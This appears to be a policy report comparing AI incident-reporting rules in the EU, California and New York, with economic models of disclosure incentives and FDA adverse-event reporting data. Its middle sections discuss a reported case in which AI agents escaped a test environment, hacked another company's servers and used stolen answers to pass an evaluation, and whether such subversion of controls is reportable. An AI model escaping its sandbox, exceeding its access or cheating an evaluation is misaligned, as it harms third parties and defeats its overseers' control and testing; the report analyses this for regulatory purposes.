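The report can be very short. California's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. New York's covers the same four items, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, so neither law guarantees the fuller account that a staged report would bring. However, New York's new oversight office can write rules requiring more information after an incident.

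The public will learn even less, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must produce an annual report with anonymised and combined information. If the office reviews an incident in mid-January 2027, just after its first annual report, the incident might not appear in one until January 2028. New York's annual reports also begin in January 2028. Such summaries work well for hundreds of cases, but a state with two or three incidents a year would have to leave out most of the detail to keep the developers anonymous.

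Both states' maximum fines are far below the EU's. California's is $1 million (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). New York's attorney general can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's new oversight office can separately fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required ownership statement or to correct false information. People harmed by an unreported incident have no right to sue under the Act. The violations Wiley lists are by large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but it's less clear that the same fines apply to them.

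Illinois also has a 72-hour reporting deadline, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a page by the government technology vendor Carahsoft. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices.

The table compares the main rules, except for the Illinois law.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Trigger | Reporting deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine |
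|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incidents | Likely causal link; outer limit runs from awareness | Immediately, and within 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement) | National market surveillance authority | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incidents | Not specified | Without undue delay | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
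| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Awareness that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office | None of its own |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Discovering the incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or safety agency for imminent danger | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incidents | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; police or safety agency for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |

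No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has escaped its controls, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis. In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, still said developers must immediately disclose incidents that involve their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

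A federal rule could eventually replace the state reports. California lets developers meet its reporting requirement by following a federal rule that its Office of Emergency Services has designated as equivalent or stricter, even if that rule doesn't require them to report to California. New York's office can also designate federal rules. Using a designated rule would save developers from filing the same report several times, but state officials might then have to get information about incidents from the federal government.

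### An agent that breaks into another firm's servers

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased agent on hacking exercises. The agent escapes the test environment, breaks into another company's servers and copies the answers to the exercises. The hacked company spends $2 million on the clean-up, and nobody is hurt.

Three of the four categories in the state laws are easy to rule out. Nobody tampered with the developer's model weights, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The catastrophic-risk category covers autonomous cyberattacks, but it requires $1 billion in property damage, far more than the $2 million here. The remaining category is deception, which, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out, is the only one in California's law that doesn't require confirmed harm.

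Arnold and Llerena apply the deception category to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They divide the category into three elements: the model must have used deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, it must have done so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and the behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

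Arnold and Llerena find the deception element arguable. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the evaluation with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they may have just used every available means to solve the task, and the public account at the time didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The requirement that the behaviour fall outside the evaluation is easier to meet, since the evaluation was meant to test hacking in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company. Catastrophic risk is the hardest element to prove. Better hacking ability makes a future disaster somewhat more likely, but so do most improvements in a model, and an intrusion with limited financial damage falls far short of 50 deaths. The incident had to meet all three elements, so Arnold and Llerena conclude that it was far from clear that the state laws covered it.

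California officials were firmer, saying the incident didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta write that, as of late November 2026, no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the three state definitions. The move to a shorter, 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois won't change that, because the deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

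EU law raises two issues: whether such an intrusion is a serious incident, and whether the Act covers an unreleased model at all.

Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the Hugging Face intrusion, because it caused none of the four kinds of harm. A company that had to rebuild its servers might call that serious harm to property, but the term is undefined and this would be a strained reading of it. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code's five-day limit has the same effect for signatories, but neither the guidelines nor the Code is binding law. An agent that takes over an abandoned website, steals nothing and causes no measurable damage is even harder to fit into the definition. TNW concludes that no reporting deadline obviously applies to a case like that.

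Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the reporting rules because it occurred before release. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the duties in Article 55 apply to providers of models already on the market. Küsters considers the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

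The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it's unclear how this limit applies when a model leaves a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. A regulator could say that the agent was operating in the real world from the moment it reached the other company's servers, and the developer could answer that it never meant to run a real-world test. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, partly takes the regulator's side and warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

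Bastians and Herbosch (2026) take a middle position in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, arguing that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may not be reportable. Fischer and Presta cite the article to support their doubts about whether the Act covered the incident, although it argues nearly the opposite about that incident.

The case suggests that reporting duties could depend on which models happen to be involved. The agents ran on two models, and Arnold and Llerena describe only one as unreleased. If the other was already on the EU market, OpenAI had duties for that model whatever the status of the first. If a similar incident involved only unreleased models, the developer would have a stronger argument for not reporting it. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but that doesn't establish whether the law required it to.

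Even the reporting form fits such incidents badly. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the Commission's framework focuses on affected users. The OECD's framework also covers other affected groups, such as businesses. In this example, the main victim is a company that never used the agent.

The company whose servers the agent entered may have clearer duties than the developer. It may have to report under the GDPR if the agent copied personal data, and under NIS2 if it belongs to a sector that NIS2 covers. But most reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data, according to Fischer and Presta. The company may also not know whose agent it was. An authority could then receive the company's report of an unknown intruder but no report from the developer, which knows which model was responsible.

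### Proposals to report before harm occurs

Arnold and Llerena object that, under the state laws, a developer has to know whether a model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it must file a report, even though investigators often need the report to work that out. They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt. They would also require reports of events that reveal unexpected behaviour, security failures, or advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking.

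*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* gives another reason not to wait for harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon, or discover that thieves have copied the model's weights, but not see what happens next. Any victims don't know that the model was involved. The paper therefore proposes escalating an incident before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. Stolen weights could meet that test even if the thieves had not yet used them, though the copied benchmark answers might not.

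Other countries have similar gaps. The mapping study, which leaves out the US and China, also found that rules in its twenty jurisdictions have no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. The rules also don't require reports of near misses or let a developer escalate an incident on the ground that the harm would be irreversible. Many existing reporting duties come from older regimes, so they fall on the businesses those regimes already covered, which are mostly companies that use AI rather than build the models. Only 22% of the provisions across the study's four areas of regulation are in binding law.

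Gailmard and colleagues, and Bommasani and colleagues, worried that a low threshold would bury important reports under trivial ones. Arnold and Llerena reply that a report with little more than a date and a short description takes a developer very little effort, so a law can require it for many kinds of event and keep the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. But they also complain that such short reports omit important details, such as how secure the test environment was, how the developer detected the breach and how soon it told the victim. They would therefore let authorities demand more after a serious event. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided the authority has staff who can tell which short reports deserve a closer look.

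Arnold and Llerena are also less concerned about speed than New York's legislators. A few severe incidents need a police response within hours, but they think many others, including intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, could have longer deadlines. If a full report would distract engineers from containing the incident, they would accept a simple notice at first and the details once the incident is over. The early notice is more useful than the full report to other companies that the same agent might attack.

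GovAI also recommends requiring developers to report near misses, and explicitly extending reporting to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It calls for rules on what data developers must preserve, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and independent investigations of the most serious cases. After an investigation, developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them.

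Requiring developers to report what they find can discourage them from looking. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies have to report only what their own risk assessments turn up, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, companies have a reason to do fewer of them or to do them badly. They propose setting minimum requirements and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. GovAI suggests trialling safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly.

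## What economic models predict about deadlines and penalties

Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty to report gives companies a reason to know less. Economists have derived a matching result in models of product safety, corporate crime and pollution. These models don't cover AI incidents or 72-hour deadlines, but they help explain which penalties discourage companies from investigating and which encourage them to.

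### What a test is worth to the company

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) considers a company that could test its product for hidden dangers. It compares a law that makes the company publish whatever it learns with one that lets it keep quiet. If silence is legal, customers can't tell whether a silent company found something bad or never looked, so the company loses some sales by staying silent, but fewer than it would by publishing bad news.

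Invented figures that fit their model show the effect. The company earns $9 million if nobody knows how risky the product is, $16 million if customers learn that it is safe and $4 million if they learn that it is dangerous. If the company has to publish the result, a test is equally likely to gain it $7 million or lose it $5 million, so on average the test is worth $1 million. If the company may hide a bad result, it gains at least $7 million half the time and loses nothing otherwise, so the test is worth at least $3.5 million. If the test costs $2 million, the company runs it only if it may hide a bad result.

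Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives customers everything that companies know, while voluntary disclosure leads companies to learn more but publish only the good news. In their model, the advantage of voluntary disclosure is that customers hear about more safe products, which matters little to an authority that collects incident reports because it wants the bad news. But the model leaves out that a company that finds a fault can often repair it, which is a better reason to worry that mandatory disclosure discourages companies from investigating.

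Less investigation isn't always harmful. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell finds that people who are allowed to keep quiet spend too much on information, some of which is foreknowledge that doesn't make anything more valuable. He therefore favours mandatory disclosure for sellers. Bar-Gill and Porat reply in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2017) that this result holds only if the buyer and seller start out equally well informed. If the seller already knows more, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome. AI developers usually know far more about their models than customers or regulators do, so Shavell's result applies poorly to them.

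### Fines that make looking expensive

A company that reports to an authority may worry more about fines than about sales. The standard argument that fines can discourage a company from monitoring its staff comes from Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, illustrate it with a company that is liable for its employees' offences. If the company doesn't monitor its employees, five of them break the law and the authority catches one in five. With a fine of F per offence, the company expects to pay F in total. If it does monitor them, only three break the law, but its records help the authority catch one in two, so the company expects to pay 1.5F plus the cost of monitoring.

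Monitoring prevents two offences but leaves the company worse off, and raising the fine, F, increases the company's loss. Monitoring adds $0.5 million to the expected fines if F is $1 million, and $5 million if F is $10 million.

Even when monitoring reduces a company's fines, the company gets only part of the benefit to society. In a variant of the example, monitoring leaves two offenders and the authority catches one in three. Monitoring prevents three of the five offences, but the company's expected fines fall by only a third.

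Arlen and Kraakman's solution is to penalise the failure to monitor. If a company that monitors properly isn't fined for the offences it finds, its own records can't increase its fines. Courts would have to decide what counts as proper monitoring, which may be hard, but Arlen and Kraakman think even a badly specified duty would lead to some monitoring. They prefer a mixed system, in which the penalty is high but falls substantially, though not to zero, for companies that monitor, investigate and report.

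An employee who commits an offence knows about it, but an AI model can fail without anyone at the developer knowing. Pollution is a closer comparison, because a company often has to investigate before it knows it has broken the law. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, describe how the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the review, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have found on its own.

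In Pfaff and Sanchirico's numerical example, the authority has a 30% chance of detecting a harm if the company has investigated, because investigations leave documents and alert potential whistleblowers. The chance is 15% if the company hasn't investigated. Suppose the harm is $3 million and the fine is $10 million. A company that has investigated expects to pay $3 million, the full cost of the harm, but one that hasn't expects to pay only $1.5 million. They would remove that advantage by imposing a larger fine on companies that hadn't investigated. If that fine were $20 million, those companies would also expect to pay $3 million.

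The authority often can't see whether a company looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using the way it discovered the harm as a clue. In their example, 70% of the investigating companies that the authority catches are caught with a revealing document, compared with 20% of the others. For a $3 million harm, the authority could charge $4 million if it found such a document and $24 million if it didn't. Both kinds of company would then expect to pay $3 million. (The article prints the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but its equations balance only at one and a third.)

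Companies usually expect the opposite, since a memo proving they knew about a fault normally makes their position worse. This approach could also encourage companies to produce memos for show. An alternative in the same article is an extra fine for harms the company would have fixed if it had looked. To use it, the authority would need to know roughly what the repair would have cost, but not what was in the company's files.

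### Rewards for reporting quickly

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models a company that already knows it has committed an offence. The company reports if the penalty for reporting is no higher than the penalty it expects if it stays silent. If it has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $20 million, its expected fine is $2 million, so it would report if the fine for reporting were $2 million or less. In the model, punishment deters offences as much as it would without self-reporting, and the authority saves the cost of catching companies that come forward.

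The reduction can shrink as evidence accumulates. Just after an incident, when the authority knows little, the company needs a large reduction to make reporting worthwhile. If the chance of detection later rises to 60%, the company would report even if it would then be fined $12 million. A fine that rose from $2 million to $12 million would therefore encourage early reporting without a fixed deadline. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes how competition authorities typically offer full immunity or a large reduction to the first cartel member that confesses. This similarly gives each member a reason to report quickly.

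Reports also cost the authority money. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, if the authority would otherwise inspect one company in ten, self-reporting saves money only if an inspection costs more than nine times as much as processing a report and collecting the payment. That could matter for a system such as CISA's, which is expected to receive 210,000 reports.

Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that some offenders don't know what they have done. A company may not realise, for example, that a chemical it uses is regulated. A discount for reporting can lead such a company to report only if the discount is large enough to make it investigate. Pfaff and Sanchirico add that the authority would still have to conduct some audits, because companies that haven't investigated have nothing to disclose.

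The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 audit policy removed the punitive part of the fine if a company found a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 10 days of discovery and corrected it within 60 days. But the policy excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm, the kind that AI incident laws address.

There is some evidence that this kind of protection works if it is limited. Guerrero and Innes compared US states' rules and toxic pollution from 1989 to 2003. Pollution tended to fall where states gave companies limited immunity or let them keep their audits confidential. It rose where states gave sweeping immunity, which Guerrero and Innes attribute to weaker incentives to prevent pollution.

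### A model of the decision to investigate

The following model is illustrative, and its figures are invented. A company notices a suspicious event, such as an odd pattern in an agent's logs, and has to decide whether to investigate. It investigates if

*p*(*b* + *qD* − *R* − *mP*) > *c*

The symbols have these meanings, with money in millions of dollars:

- *p* is the chance that the event is reportable (0.2).
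- *b* is the benefit to the company of fixing the fault (5).
- *q* is the chance that an uninvestigated incident surfaces anyway (0.1).
- *D* is what the incident costs the company if it surfaces (10).
- *R* is the cost of reporting, including legal advice, lost customers and any fine for the failure itself (4).
- *m* is the chance of missing the reporting deadline (0 at first).
- *P* is the penalty for lateness.
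- *c* is the cost of investigating (0.5).

If the event turns out to be reportable, the company gains 5 from the repair, avoids a 10% risk of losing 10, and pays 4 to report, for a net gain of 2. The chance that the event is reportable is 20%, so the investigation is worth 0.4 on average. It costs 0.5, so the company doesn't investigate. Without a duty to report, the investigation would be worth 1.2, and the company would investigate and fix any fault it found.

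The table shows how the decision changes with the rule.

| Rule | Value of investigating | Does the company look? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.40 | No |
| No duty to report (*R* = 0) | 1.20 | Yes |
| Cheaper reporting (*R* = 3) | 0.60 | Yes |
| Starting case, plus a fine of 6 for failing to investigate an incident that surfaces | 0.52 | Yes |
| Cheaper reporting, 10% chance of being late, penalty of 2 | 0.56 | Yes |
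| The same with a shorter deadline (30% chance of being late) | 0.48 | No |
| Cheaper reporting, 10% chance of being late, penalty of 6 | 0.48 | No |

The fine for failing to investigate has to be above 5 because the company pays it only if the event is reportable and also surfaces, and the chance of both is 2%. If the authority instead inspected one company in ten for ignored warnings, a fine just above 1 would be enough.

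A higher fine for the failure itself instead reduces the value of investigating. Suppose the authority adds 1 to the fine, whether the company reports the incident or someone else exposes it. A company that investigates and finds a reportable incident will certainly pay the extra 1, while a company that doesn't investigate has only a 10% chance of paying it. The value of investigating falls from 0.40 to 0.22, consistent with Arlen's result.

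Rules can make reporting less risky for the person who reports without changing fines. EU aviation rules pair a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of that person, and they require authorities to remove identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the AI Act.

The deadline and the penalty for lateness matter only if the company thinks it might be late. Their effect also depends on what starts the clock. In this model, only a company that investigates can miss the deadline, which fits a clock that starts when the company determines that an incident occurred. If the clock starts at first awareness, or at reasonable belief as in New York, a company that ignores a clear warning can also be late and may have to pay the penalty if the incident surfaces. The penalty then encourages investigation if the chance of exposure (*q*) is higher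 than the chance that an investigating company misses the deadline (*m*). If *q* is 10% and *m* is 30%, the penalty still discourages investigation. A penalty for lateness is therefore most useful when outsiders are likely to discover incidents and an honest company has enough time to meet the deadline.

### Early reports and false alarms

A short deadline can also make reports less accurate. Suppose companies notice 100 suspicious events, of which 10 are real incidents. If they review the events on day 3, they catch 9 of the 10 incidents but also flag 27 harmless events. If they wait until day 15, they still catch 9 but flag only about 4 harmless events.

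| | Reports | Real incidents among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 36 | 9 | 25% |
| Day 15 | about 13 | 9 | about 69% |

The authority learns of the same nine incidents under either deadline. Under the short deadline, it learns of them twelve days earlier but has to separate them from three times as many false alarms.

Staged reports can provide most of the speed of early full reports while avoiding most of the extra work. Companies send 36 short notices on day 3. By day 15 they withdraw 23 of them and send full reports on the other 13. If an official needs one hour to read a notice and ten to read a full report, the authority spends 166 hours in total, compared with 130 if it had waited for the full reports alone. It spends 36 more hours but gets nine warnings twelve days sooner. If companies had to send 36 full reports on day 3, the authority would spend 360 hours,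 mostly on harmless events.

This works only if companies must follow up, which California doesn't require. An authority there could receive 36 notices and have no way to tell which nine described real incidents.

False alarms make up a larger share of reports when real incidents are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 suspicious events were real and the reviews had the same error rates, the day-3 review would produce 306 reports, about 3% of them real. The day-15 review would produce about 53 reports, 17% of them real. Critical safety incidents under the US state laws are presumably very rare, so an early notice about one would usually be a false alarm even if the developer reviewed the event carefully.

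A heavy penalty for lateness can make this worse, because a company may report every suspicious event without reviewing any. The authority would then receive 100 reports, 10 of them about real incidents. The investigation model doesn't include this option, but drug companies sometimes over-report this way.

Deadlines can also speed up repairs, an effect left out of both the investigation model and the accuracy example. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) summarises a model in which a coordinator sets a date for making a software flaw public and the vendor decides when to fix it. In the model, the best deadline allows some delay, but not a very long one. The deadline makes the vendor work faster, but disclosure also helps attackers, and the fix protects only users who install it. A confidential report to an authority puts less pressure on the vendor, since customers and attackers don't hear about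 the flaw.

### Can companies avoid knowing?

The investigation model assumes that a company can choose to remain ignorant of an incident, but often it can't. If an agent shuts down a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital will tell the company. With the starting figures, the company investigates once the chance that an event is reportable exceeds 25%, so it would look into any obvious failure. The model predicts that the company will avoid investigating mainly faint signals, such as a slightly raised error rate or a few strange lines in a log. Outsiders are also least likely to notice the failures behind these signals.

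Employees and outsiders can make ignorance riskier. In the starting case, the company would investigate if the chance of exposure rose from 10% to just above 15%. Several measures could raise it:

- **Protecting and paying whistleblowers.** *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* reports that paying informants a share of fines can substantially increase the number of good tips. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends banning retaliation, but warns that very generous rewards could give AI companies an argument for resisting audits.
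- **Collecting reports from users.** Bommasani and colleagues propose voluntary reporting by users alongside mandatory reporting by developers.
- **Gathering data independently.** A dataset from the research group Transluce moved the earliest known activity in a series of AI agent incidents from May to March, and possibly to November 2025, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026).

Monitoring logs are harder to fit into the model because they make an investigation cheaper but also leave evidence for investigators to find later. AI developers record much of what their systems do, so evidence of a failure may exist before anyone decides to investigate. If logs cut the cost of investigating from 0.5 to 0.3, the company in the starting case would investigate. Arlen and Kraakman describe a comparable case, in which a securities firm tapes its brokers' phone calls to catch fraud. The tapes deter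 some fraud but also provide evidence against the firm, so it may decide not to record at all. An AI developer could similarly keep fewer logs or delete them sooner, which is a reason to support GovAI's call for rules on what data developers must preserve.

A company can have a record of an event without knowing about it. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite an estimate by Occidental Petroleum that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at four Texas facilities, which would produce 4 to 7 million pieces of data. A developer with billions of log entries can truthfully say that nobody had read the one that recorded an incident. If the law treated every entry as awareness, companies would miss deadlines for incidents they had no practical way of noticing. But companies could avoid the deadline by not reading their logs if the law counted only what a person had read. The law could avoid both problems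 by requiring companies to run reasonable automated checks and look into the alerts, though a regulator would have to decide which checks are reasonable.

The assumption that the developer benefits much from fixing the fault is also doubtful. When an agent breaks into somebody else's servers, most of the harm falls on the victim. If the repair were worth 3 to the developer instead of 5, the developer would gain nothing from investigating and wouldn't do it even if it were free. Making the developer compensate victims of incidents it ignored would give it a reason to investigate.

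The model also assumes that a company reports whatever it finds, but the company could investigate, fix the fault and say nothing. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state has some chance of discovering what a company knows, since it can demand documents and compel testimony under oath. Contracted evaluators and independent researchers have no such powers. Companies can also make it harder for the state to find out what they know by having lawyers run the internal investigation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress forensic findings to avoid creating proof of negligence.

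People inside a company may not weigh risks and benefits as the company would. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reviews experiments in which one person divides money with another. Some participants used uncertainty about the effects of their choice as an excuse to be selfish while still appearing fair. A manager might avoid bad news for similar reasons, even if the company would pay no fine. A manager who could be prosecuted for reporting late has even more reason to avoid it, because the manager would bear much of the risk of knowing about a fault while the company gained from the repair.

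## Late and uninformative reports on drugs and devices

Drug and device makers have worked under reporting deadlines for decades, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds millions of their reports. Researchers have used these records to measure three problems that are easy to confuse:

- Lateness: the report arrives after the deadline.
- Incompleteness: the report lacks facts that the authority needs, such as the date of the event.
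- Over-reporting: the company sends reports that tell the authority nothing useful.

One report can have all three faults, and fixing one can make another worse. A company may miss the deadline if it waits for a missing fact. If it files everything immediately, it will meet the deadline but may make the important reports harder to find.

### Late drug reports

Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events*, measured how often drug companies missed the 15-day limit for reporting serious and unexpected reactions. Of the more than 1.6 million initial reports that the FDA received between January 2004 and June 2014, 160,383 (9.9%) were late. Just over half of the late reports arrived within 90 days. According to Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported* (2015), 5.2% of all reports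 took 16 to 90 days, 2.2% took 91 to 180 days and 2.5% took longer.

Companies reported late more often when the patient had died. They sent 88.3% of reports involving a death on time, compared with 90.7% of the others, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. The gap is small, but 40,464 of the late reports involved a death. The gap remained after Ma and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age, sex and weight, the number of other medicines, who had told the company, and whether the report was on paper, according to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*. Ma and colleagues suggest that companies may spend more time verifying deaths, although the rule doesn't give them extra time for that.

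The problem is probably larger than it appears in the sample. The FDA has accused some companies of classifying serious reactions as less serious, which would remove those cases from the sample. The sample also excludes reactions that companies never report. In March 2026 the FDA wrote to Novo Nordisk about "serious violations" in its reporting on semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy, and cited three unreported deaths, according to PharmTech (2026).

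The 15-day limit also covers only the last part of the time between the start of a reaction and the FDA's receipt of a report. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* gives figures for the whole period. Before the FDA issued public advisories about previously unknown reactions to three drugs, the median was between 173 and 328 days. Afterwards, it was between 16 and 87 days. If companies passed on these reports as promptly as most of those that Ma and colleagues studied, most of the delay came before the companies heard of the reactions. The advisories presumably prompted doctors and patients to report sooner, which a shorter deadline for companies couldn't have done.

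### Late device reports

In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Dhruva and colleagues (2025) studied all 4,432,548 initial reports that the FDA received from device manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. They counted the days from when the manufacturer said it learned of the event to when the FDA received the report. The table compares their results with those for drugs.

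| | Drugs (15-day limit) | Devices (30-day limit) |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 90.1% | 71.0% |
| Late, within 180 days | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| After 180 days | 2.5% | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid date | Not given | 15.5% |

The BMJ Group press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* states that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. The manufacturers' own dates show that 600,497 reports were late. The share of late reports is therefore between 13.5%, if every report without a usable date was on time, and 29%, if none was.

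About 7% of death reports were late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports, which is the opposite of the pattern in the drug study. But MedTech Dive notes that manufacturers often label deaths as injuries or malfunctions, so the 7% leaves out an unknown number of deaths. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about low-risk devices.

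Three manufacturers sent 54.8% of the late reports, and Becton Dickinson alone sent 25.2% (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Smaller companies were often late too. Medical Device Network gives an average late rate of 23.4% per manufacturer. That average counts all 3,028 manufacturers equally, so the top three could have had little effect on it.

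Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of them, or about 42,000. Its manufacturer sent other reports on time throughout the period, but sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. Everhart told the Association of Health Care Journalists that such bunching suggests manufacturers are holding on to information, though perhaps not in a "nefarious way" (AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025)). Everhart and colleagues also consider that manufacturers may take time to verify events, but this would explain a delay of a few weeks better than a batch of 42,000 late reports.

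Becton Dickinson, however, told MedTech Dive that it hadn't held back customers' complaints and that its reports came from a review of 2 million old service records, connected with an inspection in March 2020. If so, the company had the information for years without recognising that it was reportable, and a shorter deadline wouldn't have changed that. The case also shows that lateness statistics make a manufacturer that searches its old files and reports what it finds look worse than one that never searches.

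About two-thirds of the late device reports took more than six months, compared with a quarter of the late drug reports. Those device reports would have been late even if the deadline had been 180 days instead of 30, so it's hard to blame the delays on a lack of time.

The study can't show whether manufacturers report urgent problems within the required 5 working days, because the FDA's database doesn't mark which reports fall under that limit. An urgent report that took three weeks would therefore count as on time.

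### Missing dates

Incomplete reports make lateness harder to measure, as the 685,094 device reports show, and make events harder to learn from. *Real-world adverse event profile and signal characteristics of bevacizumab in glioma* (2026) found that only 26.8% of the 14,285 bevacizumab reports in the FDA's drug database gave the timing of the reaction. *Mining the FAERS database reveals new safety signals for 120 mg denosumab* used the same database to study another cancer drug and found that 29% of cases had enough data to calculate how long after treatment the reaction began.

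Without those dates, a regulator can't easily tell whether a reaction appears in the first week or after a year of treatment. A tight deadline may explain some of the gaps, but the bevacizumab study points to other causes. Staff treating an emergency may not record the date, and patients on long treatments drop out of follow-up. Giving a company another month to report wouldn't help it supply a date that nobody recorded.

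### Uninformative reports from cancer trials

A report can be punctual and complete but still useless. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), Jarow, Casak and colleagues, who worked at the FDA, examined a random sample of 160 urgent reports from 2015 that sponsors of cancer drug trials had sent to the agency. They judged only 22 (14%) informative.

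Only 38 of the 160 reports met all three criteria for an urgent report (serious, unexpected and suspected to be a reaction to the drug), according to *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016). Of those 38, 16 described events that doctors would anticipate in such patients anyway, which left 22. More than half of the 160 reports described reactions that the drug's documents already listed.

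Suppose a man with advanced lung cancer gets pneumonia during a drug trial and dies. The event is serious, and the drug's documents may not mention pneumonia. But many such patients get pneumonia without taking the drug, so this one death provides almost no information about the drug.

The FDA's cancer office received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year from 2006 to 2014. If 14% were informative, its staff had to read about seven reports to find a useful one. In Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* (2017), Meredith Chuk, an FDA medical officer who worked on the audit, said the volume made real dangers much harder to detect. The reports also take up time for the doctors running the trials and the boards that protect patients.

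The 14% comes from a sample of 160, so sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 20%. The sample also came from a single office that deals with very sick patients, and over-reporting may be less common in trials of a skin cream, for example.

### Why sponsors send them

In *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA* (2022), an interview published by the clinical trials company WCG, an FDA official named Temple says that sponsors send uninformative reports partly because they worry about leaving something out. But he thinks the main reason is that the judgement is difficult, especially for a small company with no safety experts. Chuk said that in half of the uninformative reports the sponsor hadn't included any decision on whether the drug had caused the event.

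Jarow and colleagues blame the risk of liability, differences between countries' rules, and unclear thresholds for when to report patterns across many patients. A sponsor running one trial in several countries may find it simpler to send every regulator whatever the strictest one wants. UK trial staff interviewed for *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making* (2026) also mentioned inconsistencies between regulators and between sponsors.

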